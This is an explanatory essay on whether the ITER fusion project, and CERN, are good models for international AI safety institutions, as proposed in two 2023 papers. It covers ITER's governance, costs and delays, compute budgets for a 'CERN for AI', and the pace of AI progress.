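# ITER as a model for joint AI projects in Ho et al. (2023) and Maas and Villalobos (2023)

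## ITER, CERN and the two 2023 papers

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. Seven members own and run it under a 2006 treaty: China, the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. CERN, near Geneva, is the laboratory where European states have done particle physics together since 1954. Both come up often when people discuss how governments might do AI research jointly, including in two papers from 2023. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) take ITER and CERN as the model for an international body that would research the safety of AI systems. In *International AI Institutions*, Maas and Villalobos (2023) list both among the common examples of international joint research.

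### What ITER is meant to show

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei and releases energy, as happens in the sun. ITER's reactor is a tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber in which magnets hold a plasma, a gas so hot that electrons have separated from their atoms. The fuel is deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, heated to about 150 million °C. ITER's stated goal is to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating. Physicists call this ratio Q, so the goal is a Q of 10. The European tokamak JET reached a Q of 0.67 in 1997, producing 16 megawatts of fusion power from 24 megawatts of heating.

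ITER aims for a Q as high as 10 so that the plasma will supply most of its own heat. A fifth of the energy from each reaction goes to a helium nucleus, which stays trapped in the magnetic field and warms the plasma. At a Q of 10, this adds 100 megawatts to the 50 supplied from outside, so the plasma provides two-thirds of its own heat. Fusion scientists use the term "burning plasma" for one that provides more than half, and studying such a plasma is ITER's main purpose. According to ITER's *FAQs*, a higher Q would have required a larger reactor or stronger magnets, at a cost the project's goals did not justify.

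ITER will not generate electricity. The tenfold gain applies only to the plasma, because the 50 megawatts exclude the power used by the magnets, the cooling plant and the instruments. The members hope to use what they learn from ITER to design later demonstration plants that will generate electricity. ITER has not yet started running. Under the current schedule, it will start using deuterium-tritium fuel in 2039, four years later than the 2016 plan.

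### From a summit to a treaty

Soviet and Western fusion scientists had traded results since the late 1950s. In 1973 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev agreed that fusion research was a promising way to ease tension between their countries, and a joint reactor project called INTOR followed. According to ITER's *40 years ago in Geneva* (2025), INTOR was close to ITER in concept but much looser in organisation. Teams from the national programmes met in Vienna two to four times a year but never reached the actual design phase.

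The successful push for ITER came from national leaders. In the interview *Evgeny Velikhov* on ITER's website, the Soviet physicist says he approached Mikhail Gorbachev soon after Gorbachev took power in March 1985. That November, Gorbachev proposed the idea to Ronald Reagan at their Geneva summit. The last of the 13 points in their joint statement, which ITER reproduces, called for "the widest practicable development of international cooperation" in fusion. In *A (Con)Fusion of Money and Politics*, the historian Patrick McCray (2014) describes ITER as "a creature formed by the fusion of money and politics". That seems fair, since the physicists needed a much bigger machine than any they had, and both leaders wanted a visible result from improving relations.

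The rest took a long time. ITER's *History* gives the sequence:

- **1986:** the Soviet Union, the United States, Japan and the European Community's atomic energy arm, Euratom, agree to design a reactor together.
- **1988 to 2001:** the partners work from a concept to a final design. The United States leaves in the late 1990s and later returns.
- **2003 to 2005:** China and South Korea join, then India.
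- **2006:** ministers from the seven members sign the treaty in Paris on 21 November.
- **2007:** the ITER Organization comes into legal existence on 24 October, after every member has ratified.
- **2010:** construction of the buildings begins.

According to the Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics, after Canada's bid was out of contention, Rokkasho in northern Japan competed with Cadarache in southern France until the partners chose Cadarache in June 2005. The partners signed the treaty 21 years after the summit. By then they had a design and a site but no building.

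### How the members run it and pay for it

ITER is an intergovernmental organisation in the sense that governments founded and control it. Under the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006, printed in the Official Journal of the European Union), only states and international organisations can become members. Companies take part as contractors.

The ITER Council governs the project, and each member has up to four representatives on it. The Council normally meets twice a year. It must vote unanimously to appoint the Director-General, set the total budget, change how members split the costs or admit a new member, so any one member can block those decisions. It tries to decide most other matters by consensus and, if that fails, holds a vote weighted to reflect each member's contribution. Two standing committees advise the Council, one on science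 and technology and one on management, according to ITER's *Governance* page.

The central organisation, in France, sits below the Council. Its Director-General serves a five-year term, renewable once, and neither the Director-General nor the staff may take instructions from any government. ITER's organisation chart for April 2026 lists Pietro Barabaschi as Director-General. The central organisation is responsible for assembling the reactor, but the members buy most of the parts through seven procurement bodies, which the treaty calls Domestic Agencies. Each has its own staff and budget and signs its own contracts with industry. Europe's is in Barcelona. EU ministers set it up in March 2007 with a budget of €9.6 billion and a planned life of 35 years, according to CORDIS's *Ministers establish EU's ITER agency*.

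According to ITER, Europe contributes 45.6 percent of the construction cost and each of the other six members 9.1 percent. Members provide about nine-tenths of this in kind, as finished components, systems or buildings. The United States, for example, must supply the central solenoid, the magnet at the core of the tokamak. US ITER's *Hardware* page lists seven magnet modules, the structure around them, the tools for assembling them, and the electrical and cooling connections. American engineers design and make all of these to specifications that the partners have agreed, then ship them to France, where they have to fit parts from other continents.

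ITER's members share out the manufacturing because each wants its own companies and engineers to know how to build the next reactor. ITER concedes that this "considerably added to the complexity of the project". The historian Anna Åberg says the project aims both to build up fusion ability in every participating nation and to construct the first machine of its kind. In an example of hers that ITER quotes, German welders on site may work under Indian supervision and French nuclear-safety rules. Each member pays part of the cost and in return has access to all of the scientific results and to the intellectual property that the project generates.

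The ITER treaty makes leaving hard. No member could give notice of withdrawal in the first ten years, and Europe, as host, cannot withdraw at all. A member that leaves still owes its contribution to the construction cost. The treaty runs for 35 years, and the Council can extend it by at most ten. The United Kingdom, which belonged only through Euratom and was never itself a party to the treaty, dropped out after Brexit.

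### How CERN differs

CERN is older than ITER and a different kind of institution, because it has never depended on one machine. Twelve European states founded it, and CERN's *1954* gives its official founding date as 29 September 1954. Its first accelerator started up in 1957 and closed in 1990, according to IBTimes UK. A second, the Proton Synchrotron, started in 1959, and when CERN built new accelerators in the 1970s its main role became supplying them with particles. A collider 27 kilometres around followed in 1989, with four large detectors. When CERN approved the ALICE experiment in 1997, the plan was to reuse a magnet from one of those detectors. The physicist Chris Quigg attributes the laboratory's standing to this kind of continuous innovation and steady improvement.

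CERN is a standing laboratory whose members can redirect its research programme. If an experiment disappoints, they lose time and money but can run others. ITER is a single machine with one main goal, and its members agreed on the general design before they signed the treaty. It also has secondary goals, such as testing ways to produce tritium inside the reactor, and about twenty years of experiments are due to follow construction, but all of these depend on finishing the same tokamak. CERN began as a group of European states, while ITER's partners included the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) from the start, and China joined in 2003. For anyone hoping to bring rivals into a joint AI project, that membership is probably ITER's most attractive feature, whereas CERN is the better example of an institution that can change what it studies.

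ITER and CERN cooperate. ITER's *Status of Organization* page mentions a 2008 agreement that lets ITER draw on CERN's experience with superconducting magnets, very low temperatures and administration.

### The two papers

Both papers were part of a burst of proposals for global AI institutions. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recounts that in spring 2023 three of OpenAI's founders suggested an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for "superintelligence", and that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, soon backed the idea. Google DeepMind announced the paper by Ho and colleagues on 11 July 2023. Three of its eleven authors worked at Google DeepMind and one at OpenAI, and a fifth, Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto, was also a contractor for OpenAI. The others were at universities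 and research centres, among them the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio in Montréal and the political scientist Robert Trager at Oxford. Five of the authors therefore had ties to companies whose models an international safety project would need to borrow, so they were well placed to know how hard that would be but were not disinterested.

Ho and colleagues ask which benefits and risks of AI cross borders, and derive eight functions that may be needed internationally, such as safety research and compliance monitoring. They then check which of these functions existing bodies already cover, and group the eight into four possible institutions.

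| Proposed institution | What it would do | Precedents the paper names |
|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build scientific agreement on the opportunities and risks of advanced AI | The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and similar panels on biodiversity and ozone |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards, help states apply them and possibly monitor compliance | The International Civil Aviation Organization, the IAEA and the Financial Action Task Force |
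| Frontier AI Collaborative | Acquire or develop advanced AI and spread access to it, as a public-private partnership | Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance; the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria; the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank |
| AI Safety Project | Carry out technical research on AI safety at large scale | CERN and ITER |

For each institution, Ho et al. (2023) give the case in favour, the difficulties and a short, usually guarded verdict. They call the four "idealized models", leave open whether existing organisations could take on the work, and do not argue that their grouping is the best one. In *Exploring institutions for global AI governance*, which announced the paper, Ho (2023) writes that analogies with precedents are a useful start, but that AI will be unlike aviation, particle physics or nuclear technology.

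Unlike Ho et al., Maas and Villalobos wrote a literature review, which the Legal Priorities Project, a research group, published in September 2023. Matthijs Maas announced it on the Effective Altruism Forum on 27 September, giving the number of proposals as 47 (MMMaas, 2023). The current version has 49, along with 35 commonly cited examples of existing or past institutions and 24 that Maas and Villalobos think others have neglected.

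Maas and Villalobos begin with five ways to approach the international governance of AI, ranging from reliance on the foreign effects of one country's laws to the invention of entirely new kinds of institution. The review concentrates on the fourth, creating new institutions modelled on earlier ones. It sorts these into seven models by function: scientific consensus, political consensus and norms, coordination of policy, enforcement, emergency response, joint research, and the distribution of benefits. ITER comes under joint research. For each model, the review gives a description, examples, proposals for AI and any criticisms from the literature.

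Maas and Villalobos conclude that most of the proposals they read are vague about what the institution would look like. But they also say they did not always assess whether a model works, and they leave that to further research. An entry in their list of examples therefore shows only that people invoke an institution, not that it would suit AI. Ho and colleagues, by contrast, make their own proposal, though they hedge it.

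All four institutions that Ho and colleagues propose appear in Maas and Villalobos's review, spread across five of its seven models. The review came out about eleven weeks after the earlier paper and draws on it heavily, so ITER's place among the review's "common examples" may be partly due to Ho and colleagues. Counting the two mentions as independent endorsements would therefore be a mistake.

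## What the papers take from ITER

Ho and colleagues name ITER three times, each time with CERN. In a footnote to their executive summary, they tell readers to compare the AI Safety Project with "scientific collaborations like" the two. In the section on the Project itself, they write that it "would be modeled after large-scale scientific collaborations like ITER and CERN", and then that the Project, unlike those two, need not be intergovernmental. They don't discuss ITER's treaty, budget or reactor, so they must mean "modeled after" fairly loosely. The design they propose is the best guide to what they mean by it.

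### The AI Safety Project

The Project would have a large amount of compute (the chips and data centres used to train and run AI), its own engineers, and access to advanced models through agreements with the companies that develop them. It would recruit leading experts to work together on making advanced AI reliable and harder to misuse. The work would include testing models for dangerous abilities, finding training methods that reduce harmful behaviour, and working out how to deploy a model safely, such as how to monitor it and respond to accidents. Ho and colleagues hope the Project's international standing and equipment would attract researchers who would otherwise work on something else.

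The scale, the expensive shared equipment, and the gathering of specialists in one organisation carry over from ITER and CERN. Ho and colleagues reject the rule that only governments can be members, because companies and civil society groups have much of the expertise.

| | ITER | AI Safety Project |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Produce ten times as much fusion power as the heating put into the plasma | Make advanced AI reliable and harder to misuse |
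| Shared equipment | One reactor | Compute, engineering staff and access to companies' models |
| Likely or actual founders | Governments, including Cold War rivals | Actors already worried about AI risk, such as the US and UK governments, AI companies and civil society groups |
| Results | Members share the findings and the intellectual property | Safety findings go to everyone; members jointly own or cheaply license inventions with commercial value |

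Ho and colleagues use ITER as a model for a joint laboratory but not for diplomacy between rivals. They expect a small group to start the Project, since countries disagree about how dangerous AI is, and want membership to become broad only in the long run. As the row on founders shows, this is closer to CERN, which began among European neighbours, than to ITER, which began between Cold War rivals, though they do not remark on the difference. Their table of functions and goals marks safety research as "maybe" helping to ensure safe development and as no help in managing geopolitical risks.

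Ho et al. also propose a Frontier AI Collaborative to build and distribute powerful AI, but they model it on Gavi, the Global Fund and the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank rather than on ITER. Gavi promotes immunisation by funding innovation and negotiating bulk contracts with drug companies. The Collaborative could similarly buy access to AI from the leading developers or pay them to make what poorer countries need. The fuel bank is a precedent for holding a dangerous technology under international control. Citing the paper in support of an ITER-style project to build advanced AI therefore goes beyond what it proposes.

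The boundary between the two is not sharp, though. Ho and colleagues say a Collaborative would probably do safety research anyway and, with more money, could become a leading Safety Project itself. They leave open whether a Safety Project would be the best way to make AI safer, because it would be difficult to get access to models and the project might draw researchers away from the companies.

### A wider class of projects

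*International AI Institutions* places ITER in a much broader category, the joint research model. Maas and Villalobos define this as a collaboration between states or state bodies to solve a common problem or reach a common goal. Most such institutions, they write, would speed up the development of a technology to avoid a race, while others would speed up safety techniques. They list CERN, ITER, the International Space Station and the Human Genome Project as common examples, and suggest that people have overlooked two others, the James Webb Space Telescope and LIGO, an observatory that detects gravitational waves.

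The AI proposals they file under this model differ enormously:

- The AI Safety Project would research safety using models that companies have built.
- A "UN AI Research Organization", proposed by Kemp and others, would build AI in the public interest.
- The computer scientist Philipp Slusallek's "CERN for AI" would let data and knowledge flow freely between collaborators.
- Charlotte Stix's European "megaproject" would have a central headquarters, with affiliated laboratories doing most of the research.
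- Miotti's "Multilateral AGI Consortium" would run the only advanced AI facility in the world, under a global ban on building systems elsewhere above a set level of compute.

ITER is a poor precedent for a monopoly. Its treaty does not stop anyone from building another tokamak, and its members hope to do so. Maas and Villalobos seem to recognise the difference, because they give separate examples for monopolies, the Acheson–Lilienthal proposal and the Baruch Plan of 1946. Both would have put nuclear activities under an international authority, but states never carried them out.

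In describing the AI Safety Project, Maas and Villalobos call CERN and ITER "strictly intergovernmental". This is slightly stronger than Ho and colleagues' wording, but it fits ITER's membership rules. Maas and Villalobos also report "few sustained critiques" of the joint research model, which reflects how much people had written by 2023 rather than the model's merits. They found a series of objections to an "IAEA for AI", but that idea had attracted far more proposals.

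Other writers quickly took up the pairing with CERN. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, mention "budding interest" in a global safety collaboration "akin to CERN or ITER". They think it could spread the expense among leading nations and let them exchange findings securely. They repeat Ho and colleagues' warnings and suggested remedies, such as joint appointments for researchers at AI companies. They comment on ITER itself only in a footnote, where they describe it as a fusion megaproject.

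Maas, who co-wrote the 2023 review, sounded more wary by 2024. In the slide deck *Crafting International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2024), he still listed CERN, ITER and the space station as past examples of joint research, but raised the concern that such a body might speed up AI's capabilities. He recommended designing institutions for particular AI problems instead of relying on "thin analogies". He also cited research by Reinsberg and Westerwinter on why such analogies are so common: states setting up a new organisation tend to copy existing ones, because copying takes fewer resources and makes the result less uncertain. This may partly explain why ITER keeps appearing in these lists with so little said about it.

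### The argument from cost

Neither of the 2023 papers sets out in full why AI research would need an institution on this scale. The reasoning behind the comparison seems to be:

1. The research is a public good. Everyone benefits from the results whether or not they paid, so each country or company is tempted to let others pay.
2. Doing it well requires equipment with a fixed cost beyond what any one of them can or will spend.
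3. A group of states can afford the equipment, and they gain more from sharing it than they lose through the trouble of running it together.
4. States should therefore pool their money and build it.

Ho and colleagues state the first premise in a footnote, where they write that AI safety "may be underfunded by default" because it is a public good. Maas and Villalobos report a similar point from Neufville and Baum, who think a clearinghouse for AI research could correct underinvestment in basic research, ethics and safety.

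The second premise is clearest in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024). Four of its authors, Bengio, Brundage, Hadfield and Trager, had also worked on Ho et al. (2023). Sastry and colleagues group CERN, the space station and ITER together because all three have high fixed capital costs, beyond the budgets of universities and even of some countries. They argue that compute for the most advanced AI is expensive in the same way, so states could share the cost of a large computing cluster and possibly of chip factories.

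The argument depends on both premises, because governments can fund a public good that is cheap to produce with ordinary research grants, and private investors may pay for something expensive if its owner can sell it. ITER is very expensive and will never have any electricity to sell, so it meets both conditions.

Neither building advanced AI models nor researching their safety clearly meets both conditions. The most advanced models are expensive, but companies can charge people to use them, so a project that builds them fits the first condition poorly. Safety research fits it better but less obviously needs a giant shared machine. Seger and colleagues point out that researchers outside the big companies sometimes lack the computing infrastructure to run highly capable models, and that some abilities appear reliably only in the largest models, so nobody can study them on smaller ones. But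 they thought in 2023 that access to large models was not limiting interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a model, because its methods could not yet handle the largest ones.

In *CERN for AI*, a 2024 report for a Brussels think tank, Juijn, Pataki and colleagues describe several large breakthroughs in interpretability and expect further progress to take a lot of compute. If they are right, the case for a shared facility is stronger than it was in 2023. It still depends on how much compute safety research needs, and neither Ho et al. nor Maas and Villalobos give a figure.

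Sastry and colleagues also favour a joint project for reasons unrelated to cost. An international body might have more legitimacy than a company to make decisions that affect everyone. One developer might also be easier to secure than many, and members could halt work if one of them had serious safety concerns. They note that rivals have cooperated on CERN, the space station and ITER, and suggest that countries could build trust by raising their investments step by step, each in response to the others. The more a country invested, the harder it would be to hide a similar project at home, and a country with concerns could withhold its money.

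ITER's treaty does almost the reverse, because it requires members to pay their share of the construction cost even if they leave. This helps when the danger is that a member will abandon a half-built reactor. It would be poorly suited to the gradual bargaining that Sastry and colleagues describe, so an AI project with ITER's mix of members might need a very different contract.

### What the compute would cost

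Proposed facility sizes allow a rough test of the second premise. Maas and Villalobos describe a call from the open-source AI group LAION for a CERN-like supercomputing facility with at least 100,000 accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI. The United States and allied countries would set it up, and democratically elected institutions would oversee it. By 2024 a single company, Elon Musk's xAI, had begun using a cluster of 100,000 chips, according to Juijn and colleagues.

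In 2024 the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, proposed a European AI Research Council that would pool resources in the way CERN does. That autumn Reddel and Pataki wrote in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* that members of her new team were responsible for setting it up, but that it remained "a concept in search of detailed recommendations". They and their colleagues wanted something far more ambitious than earlier plans, which had focused on using AI in science.

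Juijn and colleagues put the price at €30–35 billion over three years. For that, Europe would get about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips", each containing two AI chips, which they thought would make it competitive with the leading companies by 2026. Their detailed estimate comes to €31.5 billion:

| Item | Cost over three years |
|---|---|
| Superchips | €13 billion |
| Buildings, cooling and other physical infrastructure | €6.5 billion |
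| Connections between the chips | €5 billion |
| About 3,000 staff, at an average of €500,000 a year each | €4.5 billion |
| Energy | €1.5 billion |
| Other operations | €1 billion |

More than three-quarters of this is for equipment and buildings, so Sastry and colleagues are right that the work is capital-intensive. The second premise, that it is beyond the means of any one actor, holds for universities and most governments but not for the biggest technology companies. The Commission had recently announced €800 million over three years for new AI infrastructure, about a fortieth of the proposed budget. Microsoft was spending $19 billion on data centres every quarter, so two quarters of its spending would have covered the whole plan. Google had ordered 400,000 of the same superchips. Juijn and colleagues make a narrower claim, that the investment is too large for any single European government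 or company. Even that may be more about willingness than ability, since France or Germany could conceivably afford roughly €10 billion a year.

A cluster is also useful at almost any size, unlike a reactor, which cannot hold a plasma if only half of it is built. A smaller cluster can still train smaller models. Juijn and colleagues would allow up to five campuses, and calculate that a campus with 40,000 superchips could still train systems on the scale of those that the leading companies were then developing. If the research failed, Europe could rent out the chips. States could therefore begin with less money than ITER's members had to promise, and lose less if the project failed. They could not spread the chips too widely, though, because chips training the same model have to exchange data very quickly. Juijn and colleagues warn that giving every participating country its own share of the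 hardware would waste public money.

That warning bears on one of ITER's main attractions, the work it gives to each member's own companies. The largest item in the European AI budget would go to Nvidia or another chip supplier. Most members do not make chips, so they could not contribute them in kind and would need some other return. Reddel and Pataki suggest treating members as shareholders, who would receive dividends from commercial models as well as access to data and research. This might win over finance ministries, but it weakens the first premise, because the more the project earns from its models, the less it resembles a public good that only governments would fund.

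### Whether AI safety has a target

Most of the objections to joint research that Maas and Villalobos found are practical and come from Ho and colleagues. The exception is the Vox article *Panic about overhyped AI risk*, in which Divyansh Kaushik and Matt Korda complain about loose comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons are one class of technology, built for destruction and held by states, while AI covers everything from social media to medical diagnosis and is available to private citizens.

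According to Maas and Villalobos, the pair also reject a Manhattan Project for AI safety, meaning a huge government effort like the one that built the first atomic bombs. They consider it infeasible, and they think the analogy is wrong because the Manhattan Project had a single goal, whereas "ten thousand researchers have ten thousand different ideas" about what AI safety means and how to achieve it.

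They were answering the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety*, which calls on the US government to build models far more powerful than companies can currently justify economically, in order to learn about their capabilities years in advance. The proposal concedes that the analogy "is not perfect". In a footnote about their own Safety Project, Ho and colleagues cite an article by Samuel Hammond with nearly the same title. They chose gentler precedents than the atomic bomb, but the objection applies to one of those too.

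Anyone can check whether ITER meets its target of a tenfold gain. The target guided the design long before there was a reactor, and the members could then divide that design into parts for each to make. The Safety Project aims to make AI systems "reliable and less able to be misused". Engineers could not turn that aim into a set of drawings and divide the work among seven members, and it would be hard to say when they had finished.

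CERN's members do not have to agree on one experiment, because different teams can use its equipment to pursue different questions. Chatham House, the London policy institute, describes CERN's main function as providing equipment that physicists need and could not otherwise afford. Sastry and colleagues say that a "CERN for AI", in its most general form, could likewise supply computing resources to any large AI research project. Juijn and colleagues propose running three to ten research programmes in parallel, on the grounds that nobody yet knows how to make AI trustworthy and companies mostly copy one another's methods. One programme might look for mathematical guarantees that a system will stay within set limits, while another works on interpretability.

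This is a good answer to the claim that a large public project is infeasible without a single goal. But it means that ITER is no longer the model, because a laboratory with ten research programmes sharing one machine is CERN. It also answers only half of what Kaushik and Korda said. Running several programmes makes sense when researchers disagree about how to achieve safety, but they also disagree about what safety means. Chatham House argues that AI safety involves values and effects on society as well as technical performance, and that some risks appear only once people put a system to a particular use. Particle physicists also compete for time on an accelerator, but they largely agree on what would count as a discovery. The director of an AI laboratory would have to divide compute between groups that disagree about what counts as safe, and would therefore partly decide the meaning of "safe"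 with each budget.

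## Whether a project built like ITER could keep pace with AI

A joint laboratory has to open in time to be useful. Ho and colleagues worry about speed mostly in connection with other institutions. When discussing their Advanced AI Governance Organization, they point out that international standard-setting tends to be slow, while AI changes so fast that last year's leading models are already outdated and widely available. They also suggest that governments may need something nimbler than their Commission on Frontier AI, such as less formal panels of scientific advisers. They give no similar warning about the AI Safety Project, even though its purpose is to speed up safety research.

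*International AI Institutions* also raises no concern that joint research, the model under which it lists ITER, might be too slow for advanced AI. This is a strange omission, since ITER is one of the best-known examples of a late international project. Maas and Villalobos do think that the pace at which the IAEA developed might be too slow. Citing Sepasspour and Law, they recount that it was founded in 1957, adopted a safeguards document in 1961, took the lead on non-proliferation after the treaty of 1968 and gained stronger verification powers only in 1997.

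### ITER's timetable

When the members signed the treaty in 2006, they expected to start the reactor about ten years later. In 2024 the start was still ten years away. According to Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike*, the target moved from 2016 to 2019, then to 2020, to 2025 and finally to 2034. (World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) gives the original date as 2018.)

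The most recent change is less drastic than it looks, because the reactor that starts up in 2034 will be much more complete than the one planned for 2025. The 2025 "first plasma" would have been a brief test, after which engineers would have resumed installing shielding and the system that removes heat and exhaust. Under the new plan, they will install more equipment first and then do about two years of research before the reactor reaches full plasma current.

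| Milestone | 2016 plan | 2024 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Start of operation | 2025, as a brief test | 2034, as the start of research |
| Full plasma current | 2032 | 2036 |
| Deuterium-tritium fuel | 2035 | 2039 |

Pietro Barabaschi, who became Director-General in 2022, called the abandoned first plasma "rather symbolic". He had an obvious interest in playing down the delay, but the other two milestones each slipped by four years rather than nine, which supports his view. He also admitted that earlier planning had been "too optimistic" (Science|Business, *ITER fusion project confirms more delays and €5B cost overrun*, 2024).

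Barabaschi put the extra cost at €5 billion. He would not give a new total, citing the complexity of a project whose members contribute mostly components rather than money. In October 2025 the European Court of Auditors warned that Europe's share had risen by €4.2 billion to €25.8 billion, according to *Brussels bets on fusion power* (Feore, 2026). The original estimate for the entire project was €5.9 billion, though inflation explains part of the difference.

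The European Court of Auditors' 2025 report on the EU's joint undertakings also describes how delay could threaten the project itself. The treaty expires in 2042, only three years after the reactor is due to start using deuterium-tritium fuel, and members might refuse to extend it. Competing fusion projects could also make ITER less relevant as its milestones move closer to its end date. An AI laboratory would face the danger from competing projects much sooner.

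### The recovery since 2023

ITER has recently been keeping to its schedule. A project's schedule performance index is the value of the work completed divided by the value of the work planned for the same period, so a project that is on schedule scores 1.0. ITER's index was about 0.6 before 2023, according to Les Rencontres Économiques' *Managing Complexity in Highly Coupled First-of-a-Kind Megaprojects*, and 1.03 for 2024 and 2025, according to *ITER*, Barabaschi's (2026) slides for a talk in Tokyo.

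Some of this improvement must come from the new plan, which gives ITER more time. But ITER also completed more than twice as much work by value in 2025 as in any year before 2023. In July 2026 crews lowered the sixth of the reactor core's nine sections into place almost six months early. The section weighed about 1,100 tonnes, and the lift took 30 hours and more than 100 people. World Nuclear News reports that the last section should follow in mid-2027, after which engineers will have to join all nine.

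The project recovered without a new treaty. Barabaschi reorganised the staff, renegotiated the assembly contracts and repaired relations with the French nuclear regulator. The treaty therefore can't be the only reason for the earlier delays, although the recovery came about 17 years after the members signed it.

### Delays an AI project could avoid

Much of ITER's delay came from making things nobody had made before. Its strongest magnets use a superconductor called niobium-tin. Before ITER, the world produced about 15 tonnes of niobium-tin strand a year. ITER needed almost 700 tonnes, so nine suppliers in six of the members' territories had to expand production. Making all the superconducting magnets took about 17 years, according to Barabaschi's *Progress of ITER and Its Importance for Fusion Development*.

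Some parts also arrived with defects. The edges of several vacuum vessel sections were the wrong shape for welding, so technicians had to build them up with new metal and machine them again. Corrosion had cracked cooling pipes on the thermal shields, so engineers decided to replace the pipes. The pandemic disrupted suppliers and quality checks. In early 2022, the French regulator briefly halted assembly over concerns about radiation shielding.

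An AI laboratory would have few of these problems. It could buy chips that a manufacturer already produces in bulk, and its data centre would not need a nuclear licence. Juijn et al. (2024) thought Europe could have a competitive cluster by 2026. That may have been optimistic, since a large data centre needs a site and a great deal of electricity, but the project would not require a new industry.

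An AI project would also be easier to redesign than ITER, because its researchers could abandon one training method and try another on the same chips. ITER's parts fit together so closely that changing one can force engineers to change many others. When ITER switched the armour on the reactor's inner wall from beryllium to tungsten, factories had already finished more than half of the blocks behind it, so engineers had to adjust the thickness of the new panels to suit the old blocks.

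ITER's lesson about schedules would still apply. Les Rencontres Économiques argues that very tight schedules tend to slow projects down, because one late component holds up everything after it and staff become reluctant to report problems. Governments worried about falling behind the AI companies would be tempted to set such schedules. Reluctance to report problems would be especially damaging at a laboratory whose job is to find faults in AI systems.

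### Delays it could copy

ITER's other problems came from the way its members divided authority. In a 2015 talk to the American Physical Society, *ITER--Is it a model For International Scientific Cooperation?*, Robert Iotti, who chaired the ITER Council, said that a project like this needs a complete design, strong systems engineering, an experienced organisation, a cost estimate backed by industry and someone in charge. ITER began without many of these. Iotti called it "a loose collaboration of competing interests", in which the Director-General was responsible for everything in theory but could not control the Domestic Agencies, the members' procurement bodies. Any one of these agencies could effectively block a decision.

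Even so, he did not think the model was wrong. He thought ITER would have been in far better shape if it had started under the right conditions, and he was optimistic about the changes a new Director-General had just made. The recovery since 2023 partly supports his view, but it came eight years after his talk and after another long delay.

A more favourable account comes from Robinson (2019), in *Science Mega-Project Communities*, a doctoral thesis on CERN, ITER and the International Space Station. Robinson drew on more than seventy interviews and concluded that all three had been "remarkably effective" at a time when many international institutions were deadlocked. He was mainly asking how states manage to keep working together, which is a different question from whether they finish on time. Many of his interviewees also worked in the organisations he was studying. But he is frank about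 how ITER's structure slowed it down:

- **An unfinished design.** The members greatly overestimated how complete the design was when they signed the treaty. New staff soon discovered this and had to carry out a major review.
- **No inspectors.** The treaty provided for the central organisation to station its own teams with each member to check on the work. No member ever concluded an agreement to host one.
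- **Members judging themselves.** Council representatives are responsible for delivering their own government's parts, but they also belong to the body that hears complaints when a member fails to deliver.
- **Political appointments.** Japan received the post of Director-General as part of the bargain in which it gave up its bid to host the reactor. Several early department heads were political appointees too, and one ITER director told Robinson that they had few of the right skills.

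Robinson calls the in-kind system "inherently inefficient" but also credits it with keeping the project going. About 85 percent of ITER's value goes through the members' own territories, so each government has domestic companies and jobs to protect. In his Tokyo slides, Barabaschi blames the cost partly on "political compromises", and the first remedy he lists for building ITER faster and more cheaply is to avoid "problematic sharing of deliveries".

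An AI project could largely avoid ITER's system of in-kind contributions, since most members would have to pay in money. A director with a central budget could then choose suppliers and replace bad ones. But governments would probably still want something in return, and without factory orders they might ask for a campus or a senior post. ITER's history suggests that such bargains can do as much harm as dividing the manufacturing among members. Founders could guard against this by giving the director control of hiring and spending from the start, which is easier than trying to recover it later.

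A smaller membership would also help a project keep pace. Ho and colleagues say that urgent risks may need action from a small group of leading AI states before others join, and they expect their Safety Project to begin with a few willing founders. States could start under an interim agreement and settle the permanent rules later, as they did with the satellite organisation Intelsat. But a project that starts small would lack the mix of rivals that makes ITER attractive as a precedent.

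### What a year of negotiation would mean

Even a well-designed project would take time to negotiate. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of a task by how long it would take a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it finds that the length of largely software tasks that models complete with a 50% success rate is doubling about every 3.6 months.

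The best public models can currently manage tasks of up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tests. If that limit kept doubling every 3.6 months, a year of negotiations between governments would allow about 3.3 doublings, or a roughly tenfold increase. Models could then manage tasks of about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

Single steps in setting up ITER took its members anywhere from 11 months to more than four years:

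| Step | Time taken | Doublings at METR's rate | Increase in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bringing the signed treaty into force | 11 months | 3 | About 8 times |
| Stalemate over the site | 18 months | 5 | 32 times |
| All negotiations over the site | More than 4 years | More than 13 | More than 10,000 times |

The last figure is not a sensible forecast, since few exponential trends can be relied on for that long. Even the shorter delays would matter, however. The physics of plasma did not change while ITER's members spent years arguing about a site, but by the time a joint AI laboratory opened, models would be much more capable than the ones its researchers had planned to study, and might fail in new ways.

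Safety research would not necessarily be ten times further behind after a year. METR measures what models can do, and there is no comparable measure of how well people can make them safe. Some research would also remain useful despite the delay. Ho and colleagues think that research on models' internal mechanisms may not require the latest models, and a method developed on an older model might work on its successors. More capable AI could also speed up safety research, at least where the work consists of writing code and running experiments, though it would help less with deciding what counts as safe.

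Researchers at companies, universities and government institutes would keep working during the negotiations. A late start would therefore lose only the extra research that the joint project would have done, unless governments or companies put off their own work while waiting for it. The risk of such delays would be a good reason to keep funding existing groups until the new laboratory was running.

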